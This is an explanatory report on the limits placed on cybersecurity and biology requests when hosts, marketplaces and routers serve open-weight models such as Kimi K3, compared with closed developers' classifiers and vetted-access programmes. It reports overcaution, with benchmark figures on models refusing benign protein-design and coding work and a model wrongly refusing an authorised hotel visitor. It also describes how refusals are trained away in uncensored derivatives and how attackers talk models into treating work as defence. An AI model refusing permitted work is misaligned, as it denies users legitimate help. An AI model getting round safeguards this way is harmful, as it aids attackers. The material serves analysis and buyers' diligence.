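# Limits on cybersecurity and biology requests when third parties host open-weight AI models

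## How open-weight models are served and where a request can be blocked

A large language model consists of a program and a very large file of numbers called weights, the parameters that training adjusts to encode the model's knowledge and how it tends to answer. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the file, and customers can reach the model only through a service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file so that others can run and change the model themselves. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an open-source release should also give outsiders enough code and information to study and modify the system, whereas an open-weight release can leave the training data and the model's history opaque.

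The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an unusually large open-weight model, in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips). Few organisations have such machines, so many rent access from a host, a company other than the developer that runs an open-weight model and sells access to it. On the day the weights came out, the programmer Simon Willison counted seven providers offering the model through a single service (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Each host decides what to refuse, log or forbid.

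### Dual-use requests

Developers of the most capable closed models block or reroute many requests about cybersecurity and biology on their own services. The hard cases are dual-use requests, whose answers could serve defence or research as well as attack. For example, a hospital's security analyst might find an unfamiliar script on a server and ask a model what it does. The explanation that helps the analyst clean the server could also help a criminal improve the script. In biology, a vaccine researcher might ask which changes to a virus's surface protein would let it escape existing antibodies. The researcher needs the answer to update a vaccine, but someone hoping to make the virus harder to control would want the same answer. The harm depends on who is asking and why, which the text of the request may not reveal.

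Limits that judge a request only by its text therefore block some legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. This happened to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after OpenAI agents broke into its servers. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the guardrails on Anthropic's closed models mistook Hugging Face's reverse engineering for an attempted exploit and blocked it, and the company turned to open-weight models for help with the investigation. Ordinary programming can also trigger guardrails. Moonshot reported that 10% of the tasks in its in-house coding benchmark set off the cyber guard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though Moonshot competes with OpenAI.

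### One request, five routes

Suppose the hospital analyst wants Kimi K3 to explain the script. The most direct route is the developer's own service. Moonshot sells the model through its apps and its API, the interface through which other programs send requests. On this route, one company trained the model, holds the analyst's account, runs any filters and wrote the terms. It can also withdraw a version of the model. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight release gpt-oss-120b, which nobody can withdraw.

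If the analyst buys from a host instead, Moonshot doesn't handle the request. Baseten, a host that prepared Kimi K3 for launch day, has described how its engineers got the model to produce its first fragment of text. They set up the hardware, loaded more than 1.4 terabytes of weights and started an inference engine, the software that turns requests into answers. None of those steps puts a filter in front of the model, so a host that wants one has to add it.

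The same model name can thus refer to rather different products. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025, when the platform they used listed 29 providers, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. They argue that customers buy a "service object", defined by the model variant, provider, protocol, context limit, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. They name "safety wrappers" among the things that differ between providers of one model, but they measured price, speed, capacity and compatibility, so their results cannot show how much refusals vary.

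The third route runs through a cloud marketplace that resells a host's service, so it involves more parties. Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, lists a model called *FW-Kimi-K3*. Moonshot AI developed the model, and Fireworks AI, a host, publishes it and runs it on its own infrastructure. According to the technology news site TechNode, Microsoft provides the environment for procurement, identity, billing and governance. The analyst signs in with Microsoft, and the script then passes from Microsoft's systems to Fireworks's.

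Responsibility for the limits in this stack is harder to establish. Microsoft labels the offer a "Non-Microsoft Product" with its own data-handling rules. Fireworks AI advertises itself as a first-party provider inside Foundry "under Microsoft's terms", which a procurement officer could easily take to mean that the offer is a Microsoft product. In a setup guide from May 2026, when the offer was still in preview and did not yet include Kimi K3, Microsoft said that it did not evaluate the safety of models on this route and that customers were solely responsible for judging whether a model suited their purpose. According to the same guide, however, a Microsoft guardrail applies to every deployment unless the customer picks another. The script may therefore meet a Microsoft filter, then anything Fireworks has added, then any refusals Moonshot trained into the model, and an analyst whose request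 is blocked may struggle to tell which of them was responsible. Customers can also upload their own weights to run on Fireworks' machines, so the model behind a Foundry address may be one that its developer never tested. The code platform GitHub (2026) has a comparable arrangement, in which it offers Kimi K3 in its Copilot assistant and hosts the model on Fireworks.

A router is a service that passes each request on to one of several hosts. At OpenRouter, the service Willison looked at, the router chooses the host unless the customer does, and if a request fails it tries one of the remaining hosts. Each host sets its own logging rules and terms of service, which OpenRouter collects for customers to compare. An analyst who keeps the default settings could send the same script twice in a week and face different limits each time. A router can also inspect requests and impose its own limits.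 OpenRouter has announced that it will screen requests for child sexual abuse material.

The remaining route is a self-run model, an open-weight model that an organisation operates on hardware it owns or rents. The hospital's script does not go to an outside service, so no host can refuse it or keep a copy. Hardware is the main obstacle, although the model needs less of it than Moonshot's recommendation suggests. The user report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a working setup on two machines with eight Nvidia chips each.

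### Where a limit can sit

Limits can be applied in six places on any of these routes. Two of them, the training data and refusal training, build the limit into the model itself.

A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns certain things. Casper and colleagues review several studies in which such filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. A filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, so the results evidently depend on how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering would work for cybersecurity, because offensive hacking and defence are "closely intertwined". For example, a model that knew nothing about malicious scripts could not help the hospital.

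Refusal training makes the model itself decline certain requests. Each developer decides how much of it to do. When the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. A request to explain a script would presumably meet even less resistance. Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away, producing a modified copy called an uncensored derivative. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under one common search term for such copies. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can at best make this tampering burdensome.

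The other four places are outside the model. A safety classifier is a program that checks requests or answers and can block, flag or reroute them. It is separate from the model, so an operator can switch it off without changing the weights. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the two institutes tested American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, but the publicly sold versions keep them on. Hosts can use an existing classifier, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, but whoever deploys it decides "how, if at all" to use its conclusions.

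Account checks examine who is making a request instead of its text, which can be the same for legitimate and harmful uses. The most developed checks support trusted access programmes, in which a developer loosens limits for vetted users. Such a programme might suit a hospital's security team. Hosts could vet customers in the same way, but it is difficult. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that checks on customers who rent computing power for training cover a few large, identifiable buyers with long-running jobs, whereas a company answering requests handles a great many small requests, often generated by software.

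Monitoring after the fact means reading logs for signs of misuse and then closing accounts or reporting them. Anthropic did this when it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, which was possible because the requests ran on its own systems. The method conflicts with zero data retention, a host's promise not to store prompts and answers, because it leaves no logs to review. OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring on its own service and grants zero data retention only to customers it has approved, while OpenRouter marks some hosts as keeping data solely to prevent abuse. Neither approach suits every customer, since a hospital, for example, may have good reasons not to want its scripts and server details stored.

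Finally, contract terms can restrict requests, mainly through the acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a service. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers. Developers of closed models often put the restrictions in their terms of service, while open-weight developers increasingly wrote them into the model's licence. OpenAI publishes a usage policy alongside the licence for gpt-oss. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 licence is less restrictive. It requires users to obey the law, and a business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement once its revenue, including that of its affiliates, passes $20 million in twelve months. Companies that run the model for internal use are exempt from that requirement, as are routers that merely relay requests to another company's host. Moonshot could use these agreements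 to require safety limits from large hosts, but the public licence doesn't require any. Even a strict policy can't stop a prohibited request by itself, because someone has to notice the breach.

### What changes hands with the weights

The table shows who controls each of the six limits on each of the five routes. The last column covers what happens when the weights pass from the developer to someone else.

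| Limit | Developer's own service | Host | Marketplace reselling a host | Router | Self-run model | Does it survive the handover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Yes, but further training can add missing knowledge |
| Refusal training | Developer | Developer, unless the host alters the weights | Developer, unless the host or customer alters the weights | Developer, unless the chosen host alters the weights | Developer, until the organisation alters the weights | Yes, but further training can remove it |
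| Safety classifiers | Developer | Host | Marketplace, host or both | Chosen host; the router can add its own | The organisation | No |
| Account checks | Developer | Host | Mainly the marketplace | Mainly the router | The organisation, for its own staff | No |
| Monitoring after the fact | Developer | Host | Host and marketplace, as their terms allow | Chosen host and router | The organisation | No |
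| Contract terms | Developer | Host, plus the developer's licence | Marketplace and host, plus the licence | Router and chosen host, plus the licence | The developer's licence and the organisation's own rules | The licence does; service terms do not |

The first two rows show why a newly downloaded model may still refuse some requests. Those refusals cannot be relied on for long, because a later holder can alter the weights and the developer cannot recall the weights. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not add mitigations or revoke access after release, and that some businesses would have to build extra safeguards to replicate the protections on OpenAI's own service.

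It is feasible for hosts to rebuild these limits. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules at the point where a model answers requests, and found that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial use. Controls on the platform can also keep working after the model is changed. For example, a host's classifier still checks the traffic of a customer who has trained the model to stop refusing. But Ansari's ratings hold only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. A developer's good intentions do not bind hosts, so a buyer has to ask which of these limits each host has rebuilt, and who gains or loses where it has not.

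## What frontier developers block on their own services

The natural comparison for a host's limits is with those that the developers of the strongest closed models apply on their own services. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), one of several tests described below, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all run a filter that can stop a request before the model has considered it. The filters differ in what they cover and what happens when they fire, and they change quickly. Anthropic adjusted its own at least four times between June and November 2026, so any comparison with a host needs a date and a model version.

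### Blocked, rerouted and allowed requests

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strict cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations and individuals.

When one of Fable's safety classifiers flags a request, a weaker model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Fable 5.2 falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests and to Opus 5 for biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists the same two fallbacks for Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model than Fable. The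 table combines these rules with Anthropic's help pages on verification and on Fable 5.1, the previous version.

| Request from an unverified customer | Usual outcome |
|---|---|
| Reviewing code, patching known flaws, triaging security alerts | Goes through |
| Looking for vulnerabilities in one's own source code | Goes through |
| Analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is exploitable | A classifier may interrupt it |
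| Penetration testing (an authorised attack on a system), writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws | Goes to Opus 4.8 |
| Writing ransomware, stealing data in bulk | No answer, and an ordinary verification application does not change that |
| Everyday health questions, understanding lab results, learning biology | Goes through |
| Dual-use work in virology, toxicology or molecular design | Goes to Opus 5 |

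Fable's biology limits are broader than its cybersecurity limits because they cover most research tasks. Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic judges it less capable of the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. A virologist whose question is rerouted from Fable to Opus 5 may therefore still get a useful answer. Rerouting limits the quality of the help, and only some requests get no help.

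The evidence on OpenAI and Google comes from press reports and outside tests, and is less precise. In July 2026, CNA reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had protections designed to block cybersecurity work, which is consistent with Moonshot's finding that a tenth of its coding tasks triggered them. In the biology tests below, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused often, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did.

### What the customer sees

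In Claude's apps, a notice tells the user that the model has changed, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* notes that the classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A hospital analyst who asks a harmless question about a suspicious script could therefore be blocked because of the script itself.

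Software that calls a model through an API gets less help when a request is blocked. Switching is off by default on Claude's API, and a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks, found that these responses had the stop reason "refusal" and no content. A program that checks only for error codes would treat them as empty answers. OpenAI's service made the call fail with a message about possible cybersecurity risk, and Gemini returned a fixed sentence about its filters. Anyone comparing these services has to check for all three signals, as well as refusals that the model writes in its own words.

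None of the signals shows what caused a block. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* notes that customers see the same API-level block whether it comes from a check on the request, a check on the answer or another safeguard.

The wording of a block can also alarm people who have done nothing wrong. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find interesting patterns in new configuration options for git, a common tool for tracking code changes. Claude Code returned an error stating that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, however, a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

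Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers stop before any answer appears, but not for those that its cybersecurity classifiers stop at the same point. It wants to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and it reports that false alarms are rarest in the categories it charges for. A laboratory doing legitimate work still pays each time the biology classifiers stop one of its requests this way.

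A developer can also weaken a model's answers without telling the user. Anthropic originally planned to do this in Fable 5 for requests about building frontier language models, and disclosed it only in the system card, the technical document published with a model. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made those fallbacks visible, as its cybersecurity and biology fallbacks already were (Willison collected the statements). This matters for hosts because a customer could hardly detect such a limit from the answers alone.

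### Trusted access programmes

Security staff whose work is repeatedly blocked can apply for looser limits. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it opens | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | No default limit | Two days |
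| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | 25 | None |

The hospital analyst would need only the first tier. The hospital would have to verify its identity, describe its security work and attest that staff log in with a second factor and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, long-lived API keys are no longer acceptable. Red Team Access requires background checks and proof of competence, such as recognised testing certificates or credit for finding a published vulnerability.

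Two conditions could deter the hospital. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the programme, unless the organisation already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos, so the analyst's scripts would be stored. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control, but the option is not yet generally available. Approval also covers only the organisation's own systems, so a security firm investigating the break-in on the hospital's behalf would need separate approval for that service.

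Anthropic can refuse an applicant for reasons largely unrelated to competence. An October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page listed the legal environment an organisation works in, the risk that a third party could compel access, and whether its customers are mainly military, intelligence or police bodies. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and it still blocks some approved users' requests by mistake. Organisations outside the programme can use the stronger model, Mythos 5.2, only through Claude Security, a product that scans Claude Enterprise customers' code for flaws.

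None of the cybersecurity tiers changes the biology limits. Biologists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to Mythos for their own research and development. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company built the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time of that release. Anthropic had expanded the program by November.

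The limits also apply to customers who buy Claude through a cloud company. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on 6 August, first on its own apps and platform, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. Cloud customers could therefore have had the older classifier for a while.

Exemptions take more work to carry over to cloud platforms. An approved organisation has to link its cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and switch on its tier there. On Microsoft Foundry it must deploy a Claude model first, and on Google's Agent Platform it must also agree to share data with Anthropic. The programme normally requires that people can review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support this, so only organisations with a data retention exemption can use the programme there. Other Amazon customers can use Claude Platform on AWS, a separate offer. Access to Mythos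 through a cloud platform starts about five business days after approval.

OpenAI also has a trusted access programme. It admitted Hugging Face in July 2026, but Hugging Face had already used an open-weight model the week before to analyse the break-in. Even two days is a long wait during an incident, so organisations have good reason to apply before one happens.

### How much legitimate work the limits stop

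*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 protein-design requests in 47 sets of three. The requests in a set share the same task but have different target proteins. One set, for example, asks for a binder (a protein that attaches to a chosen target) against a human protein, which counts as benign, a tuberculosis protein, which counts as borderline, and a bacterial toxin, which counts as dual-use. In May 2026 the team sent every request five times to each of 19 models, and a panel of other models sorted the answers into refusals and degrees of help. The team also used 15 separate requests, with an explicitly harmful aim and no research context, to check whether each model could refuse at all.

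| Model | All requests refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Youden's J | Plainly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
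| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |

The first column of figures shows the raw refusal rate, which is a poor guide to how well a model distinguishes risky requests from harmless ones. Youden's J measures this directly by subtracting the share of benign requests refused from the share of dual-use requests refused, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. Kimi K2.6, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, refused the most but had a J score near 0. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, ranked seventh for refusals and first for separation. Between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of benign requests more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use requests could not rise because they were already at 100%. A buyer who looked only at the raw rate would have thought Opus 4.7 was safer, even though its J score had fallen.

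J counts every refusal in the dual-use group as correct, even though those requests kept a legitimate research setting and a binder against a toxin could be a step towards an antidote. Weidener and colleagues also calculated J with the 15 plainly harmful requests in place of the dual-use group, which raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.13 to 0.92 and left Opus 4.7 at 0.23. Whether Google's light limits look sensible therefore depends on whether one wants toxin research refused, but Opus 4.7 blocked too much benign work on either measure. Counting refusals also misses partial, hedged help, which Gemini gave on 64% of the dual-use requests.

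Wintermute and colleagues tested whether the limits catch hazards that a request's wording does not reveal. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which look ordinary but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. One red-team task is a request for help producing an unnamed protein that turns out to be toxic. One routine task is a request for molecules that bind to cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. The team ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team ones.

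Most of these refusals came from the filter in front of the model. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many red-team tasks (the correlation was 0.91), which suggests that words such as "pathogen" triggered both kinds of refusal. When the team asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught slightly more of the hidden hazards (14.5% to 19.6%, compared with 13%). But GPT-5.5 itself then rejected 20% of routine tasks, in addition to those its filter stopped. The hidden hazards were also hard to find, so a low refusal rate on them partly reflects limited skill at reading biological data.

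Closed models sometimes refuse harmful requests that are worded to look harmless. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a task that conceals an attempt to evade DNA order screening. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, seldom refused.

Zhao and Lin got quite different results when they gave 12 models office work, such as approving payments and sharing customer records, and paired each suspicious request with a similar legitimate one. Filters ended only 10 of 13,500 runs in early November 2026, all on suspicious requests and eight on the same task about leaking secrets. Google's filters ended four of these runs and Anthropic's ended six. OpenAI's filters ended none, although GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol still left 15.8% and 11.6% of the legitimate tasks unfinished, partly because of the models' own caution.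 In two of three attempts, GPT 6.1 Sol refused to tell a visitor a hotel guest's room number and did not check the guest file, which listed the visitor as authorised.

These results are consistent because they cover different kinds of work. A filter tuned to biology and hacking is much more likely to react to a request about Ebola than to a payment approval. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions at launch, which fits this pattern because most sessions have nothing to do with either field. RefusalBench names the risky target in the request, so a filter that reacts to words refuses more as the risk rises. BioSecBench-Refusal hides the hazard in the data and puts the alarming words in the routine tasks, so the same filter refuses routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The two benchmarks also differ on what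 counts as a mistake, because one treats a binder against a toxin as dual-use and the other treats it as routine. An organisation that wants to predict how much of its work would be refused should test a sample of its own requests.

Neither biology benchmark covered Fable. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and that its safeguards are equally robust. Customers should notice fewer blocks, but these figures don't measure how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

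### The case for strict limits and the complaint against them

Developers knowingly block some harmless requests. Anthropic argues that misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic, and that this risk outweighs the downside of turning away harmless work. In July 2026 it introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier even though the classifier flagged more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. A customer's stated purpose is little help in sorting requests, because attackers lie. CNA reported that in several recent break-ins, attackers had persuaded models that the work was legitimate defense.

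Defenders object that the limits restrict only the people who obey them. After the July breach, Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called for every defender to have stronger models without restrictions, "especially open ones". Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage".

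The strength of this objection depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. The news site Semafor judged in July that Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at finding vulnerabilities, so limits on those models still denied attackers some capability. But Hugging Face found an open-weight model good enough for analysing the traces of a break-in, so blocking that work on closed models mostly hurts defenders. Anthropic has since loosened its limits, allowing Fable from version 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them.

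Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argued that developers should keep the limits but decide more carefully who gets which capabilities. Trusted access programmes attempt roughly this, but they work best for organisations with certificates, managed devices and time to apply. An independent researcher, however skilled, can get Defense Access from Anthropic but nothing higher.

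## Reading a host's terms, licence and settings

A hospital that does not want to wait for a developer to vet its security team can rent Kimi K3 from a host instead. Anthropic explains its cybersecurity tiers on one page, but to find out what a host will refuse, store or punish, the hospital has to check the host's terms of service, a separate use policy, the model's licence, the technical documentation and the customer's account settings.

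### What to look up

1. Save dated copies of the terms and find out which document prevails. At the host DeepInfra (2026), a customer's signed order overrides the general terms on most points, and the promise not to store prompts overrides every other policy or web page the company publishes. Terms also change quickly. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy Restrictions*, an entry from a service that tracks online contracts, notes two changes to the terms of another host, Together AI, within 30 days in spring 2026.

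2. Search the acceptable use policy for words such as "malware", "exploit", "weapons" and "biological", then read the catch-all clause. Some hosts, including Together, put part of their rules in a separate policy, which they can change without touching the main contract.

3. Read the model's licence, because hosts generally leave customers to comply with it. The rules can differ between models in one catalogue. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon's cloud company sells Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models under the licences published with them, while Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock under its own usage policy. That list does not apply to Amazon Bedrock Marketplace, a neighbouring catalogue that may offer the same models on different terms. AWS advises public bodies to check the provider's policy before they put engineering work into a model.

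4. Look for filters that run by default. A host with a working filter can name what it covers and what a blocked customer sees. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that Bedrock checks images for child sexual abuse material and may return a specific error, HTTP 400, when it finds some. VESSL, a cloud company, reserves the right to apply automated filters to prompts and answers where "reasonably necessary", which leaves open how often it does so.

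5. Check data retention for each feature, since one promise rarely covers all of them. Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention* explains that Fireworks stores no prompts or answers from open models by default. But its Responses API, an interface that keeps track of a conversation for the customer, stores whole conversations for 30 days unless the customer sets an option called "store" to false. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, lists retention periods for individual model providers separately from its main AI privacy page.

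6. Find out who can open an account, and whether the host asks for identity documents, a registered business or only a payment method.

7. Find out what happens after a violation. The host might warn the customer, suspend the account or report it to the authorities. Even large developers have published little about this. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, only three of the ten leading developers surveyed in 2023 disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they did.

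A host that publishes nothing on one of these points may still have a control. It might keep a filter secret to stop attackers from studying it, or it might never have documented the filter, so the customer has to ask.

### Eight services compared

The table applies these steps to eight services. Its information on Fireworks comes partly from ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy* and two related entries, which quote Fireworks' terms as of May 2026. Fireworks has since changed its rules on disputes. Databricks, a data and AI platform, publishes special terms for Moonshot's Kimi models. A dash marks a point that the documents named in this section don't settle, so a buyer should ask the host about it.

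| Service | Bans on cybersecurity and biology misuse | Automated checks on open-weight models | What the service keeps | Who may sign up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Unlawful use, promoting violence or harm, and anything Fireworks considers "harmful or objectionable"; the clause names neither field | None described in its retention guide or on its Kimi K3 page | Metadata such as token counts; conversations on the Responses API for 30 days by default | Anyone able to form a binding contract |
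| Together AI | Developing weapons or malware; a separate policy also applies | – | – | – |
| Baseten | Customers must forbid their own users any activity related to chemical or biological weapons; no clause on attacking other people's systems, beyond obeying the law | None described; customers must provide guardrails | No prompts or answers on products designated as zero data retention, with some exceptions | Customers not subject to sanctions |
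| DeepInfra | Storing or transmitting malware, and illegal use; biology not named | None described in its terms | Request metadata, plus records needed to investigate abuse | Customers not subject to sanctions |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS's own policies, plus those of the model's developer | AWS may run automated abuse detection | No rule for keeping text from open-weight models; may keep images flagged as child abuse material | AWS account holders |
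| Databricks (Kimi models) | None in the Kimi terms; the main customer agreement also applies | – | – | Databricks customers and their authorised users |
| Microsoft Foundry (Kimi K3 run by Fireworks) | – | A Microsoft guardrail unless the customer picks another, according to a May 2026 guide | Different data rules from Microsoft's own apply | Microsoft customers |
| VESSL | Set out in a separate policy | VESSL may filter prompts and answers | By default, nothing after it has returned the answer | – |

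The wording of a ban can matter more to defenders than to attackers. Together forbids its customers to develop malware, so the hospital analyst who asks what a suspicious script does is clearly within the rules. DeepInfra forbids its customers to "store or transmit any malware" using its service. A literal reading covers the analyst, because she has to send the script to the model to have it explained. DeepInfra probably wrote the clause to protect its own machines, but a hospital that plans to analyse malware there regularly should get written confirmation that this is allowed.

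Baseten has the most specific biology clause of the eight, but it has a similar problem. Customers must forbid their end users from using the service for anything that relates to chemical or biological weapons "or precursors". A company selling software to laboratories that develop antidotes would have to decide whether its users' work "relates to" such weapons. The clause also rules out activities relating to government intelligence organisations, which could exclude some national cyber defence agencies. It applies to the outside users of a customer's product, while for the customer's own employees the terms require lawful use and add no separate biology rule.

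The vaccine researcher could not tell from these clauses whether she may ask which mutations help a virus escape antibodies. In practice, Anthropic reroutes such requests to a weaker model. The hosts mostly ban requests based on their purpose, and hers is legitimate, so she seems free to ask unless the model refuses.

The hosts also vet new customers much more lightly than Anthropic does for its higher tiers. Baseten and DeepInfra require customers to declare that they are not on a sanctions list or based in a sanctioned territory. Neither company's terms mention proof of competence or a description of the intended work. Baseten can ask for more information if it sees signs that a customer is breaching sanctions, such as traffic from one of those territories.

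### What the Kimi K3 licence requires

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires people to obey the law but does not otherwise restrict what they may use the model for. None of its five clauses mentions cybersecurity or biology.

The clause about sellers covers "Model as a Service", which means giving others access to the model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. A company that builds Kimi K3 into a specific feature of its own product falls outside this definition, however large it is. For hosts that meet the definition, the $20 million rule also covers modified versions, so a large host would need Moonshot's agreement to sell an uncensored derivative. But the licence lets anyone make and publish one.

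Moonshot also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. The company attached conditions to the weights about its income and reputation, but none about filters, logs or checks on customers.

The separate agreements could also contain misuse controls. The requirement to make a deal is new with Kimi K3. In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham Webster and Kevin Xu call the revenue threshold "comically low" and note that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it. They expect Moonshot to receive a share of the hosts' revenue.

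Two sets of published terms suggest what developers ask for in such deals. Databricks forbids customers from using Kimi models or their output to build competing products, and from removing notices and attributions. It can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach. These conditions protect Moonshot's business, and the ban on building competitors is stricter than anything in the public licence. The Kimi terms have no clause on cyberattacks or biological weapons, though Databricks' general customer agreement still applies.

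Baseten's *Supplemental Terms for Model Labs* covers the models listed in an exhibit, so a Kimi K3 customer has to check whether the model is on the list. Baseten says its agreements with these developers restrict how they use customer information, bar them from poaching customers, and let Baseten audit them. Baseten does not mention misuse in this description. It also promises never to pass prompts or answers to the developer, so a developer could not monitor Baseten's customers for misuse.

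Under the supplement, either Baseten or the developer can withdraw a model from Baseten's service at any time. This gives developers back a power they lose when they publish weights.

An agreement between Moonshot and a host may still contain misuse clauses that customers never see. Webster and Xu argue that the US government could block such a commercial agreement more easily than a free download. If it did, the host might have to stop selling Kimi K3 for reasons unrelated to how customers use it.

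Microsoft warns on its Foundry listing for FW-Kimi-K3 that customer data will leave its systems and that its documentation on where Foundry stores data does not apply. It makes customers responsible for deciding whether they can accept this. A hospital that has approved Foundry for sensitive material would therefore still need to review Fireworks' data rules before sending scripts to this model. Fireworks offers an endpoint that runs only in the United States, at a 10% surcharge, but a customer buying through Foundry should confirm that the option exists there.

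### Open models as an alternative to vetted access

Some hosts advertise the absence of an access gate as a benefit. Fireworks AI's *Trilogy’s Playbook for Open-Weight Cybersecurity with Kimi K3* promotes a guide to using Kimi K3 in defensive security, written by Trilogy, a company that works with Fireworks. Trilogy argues that defenders must continually check every code repository, sort through every scan and retest every fix, so a slightly weaker model that they can afford to run constantly is more useful than a stronger one that is "gated, expensive, or unavailable during the incident". Fireworks concedes that trusted access programmes may be justified for the services that run them, but considers them an operational risk for defenders who rely on them.

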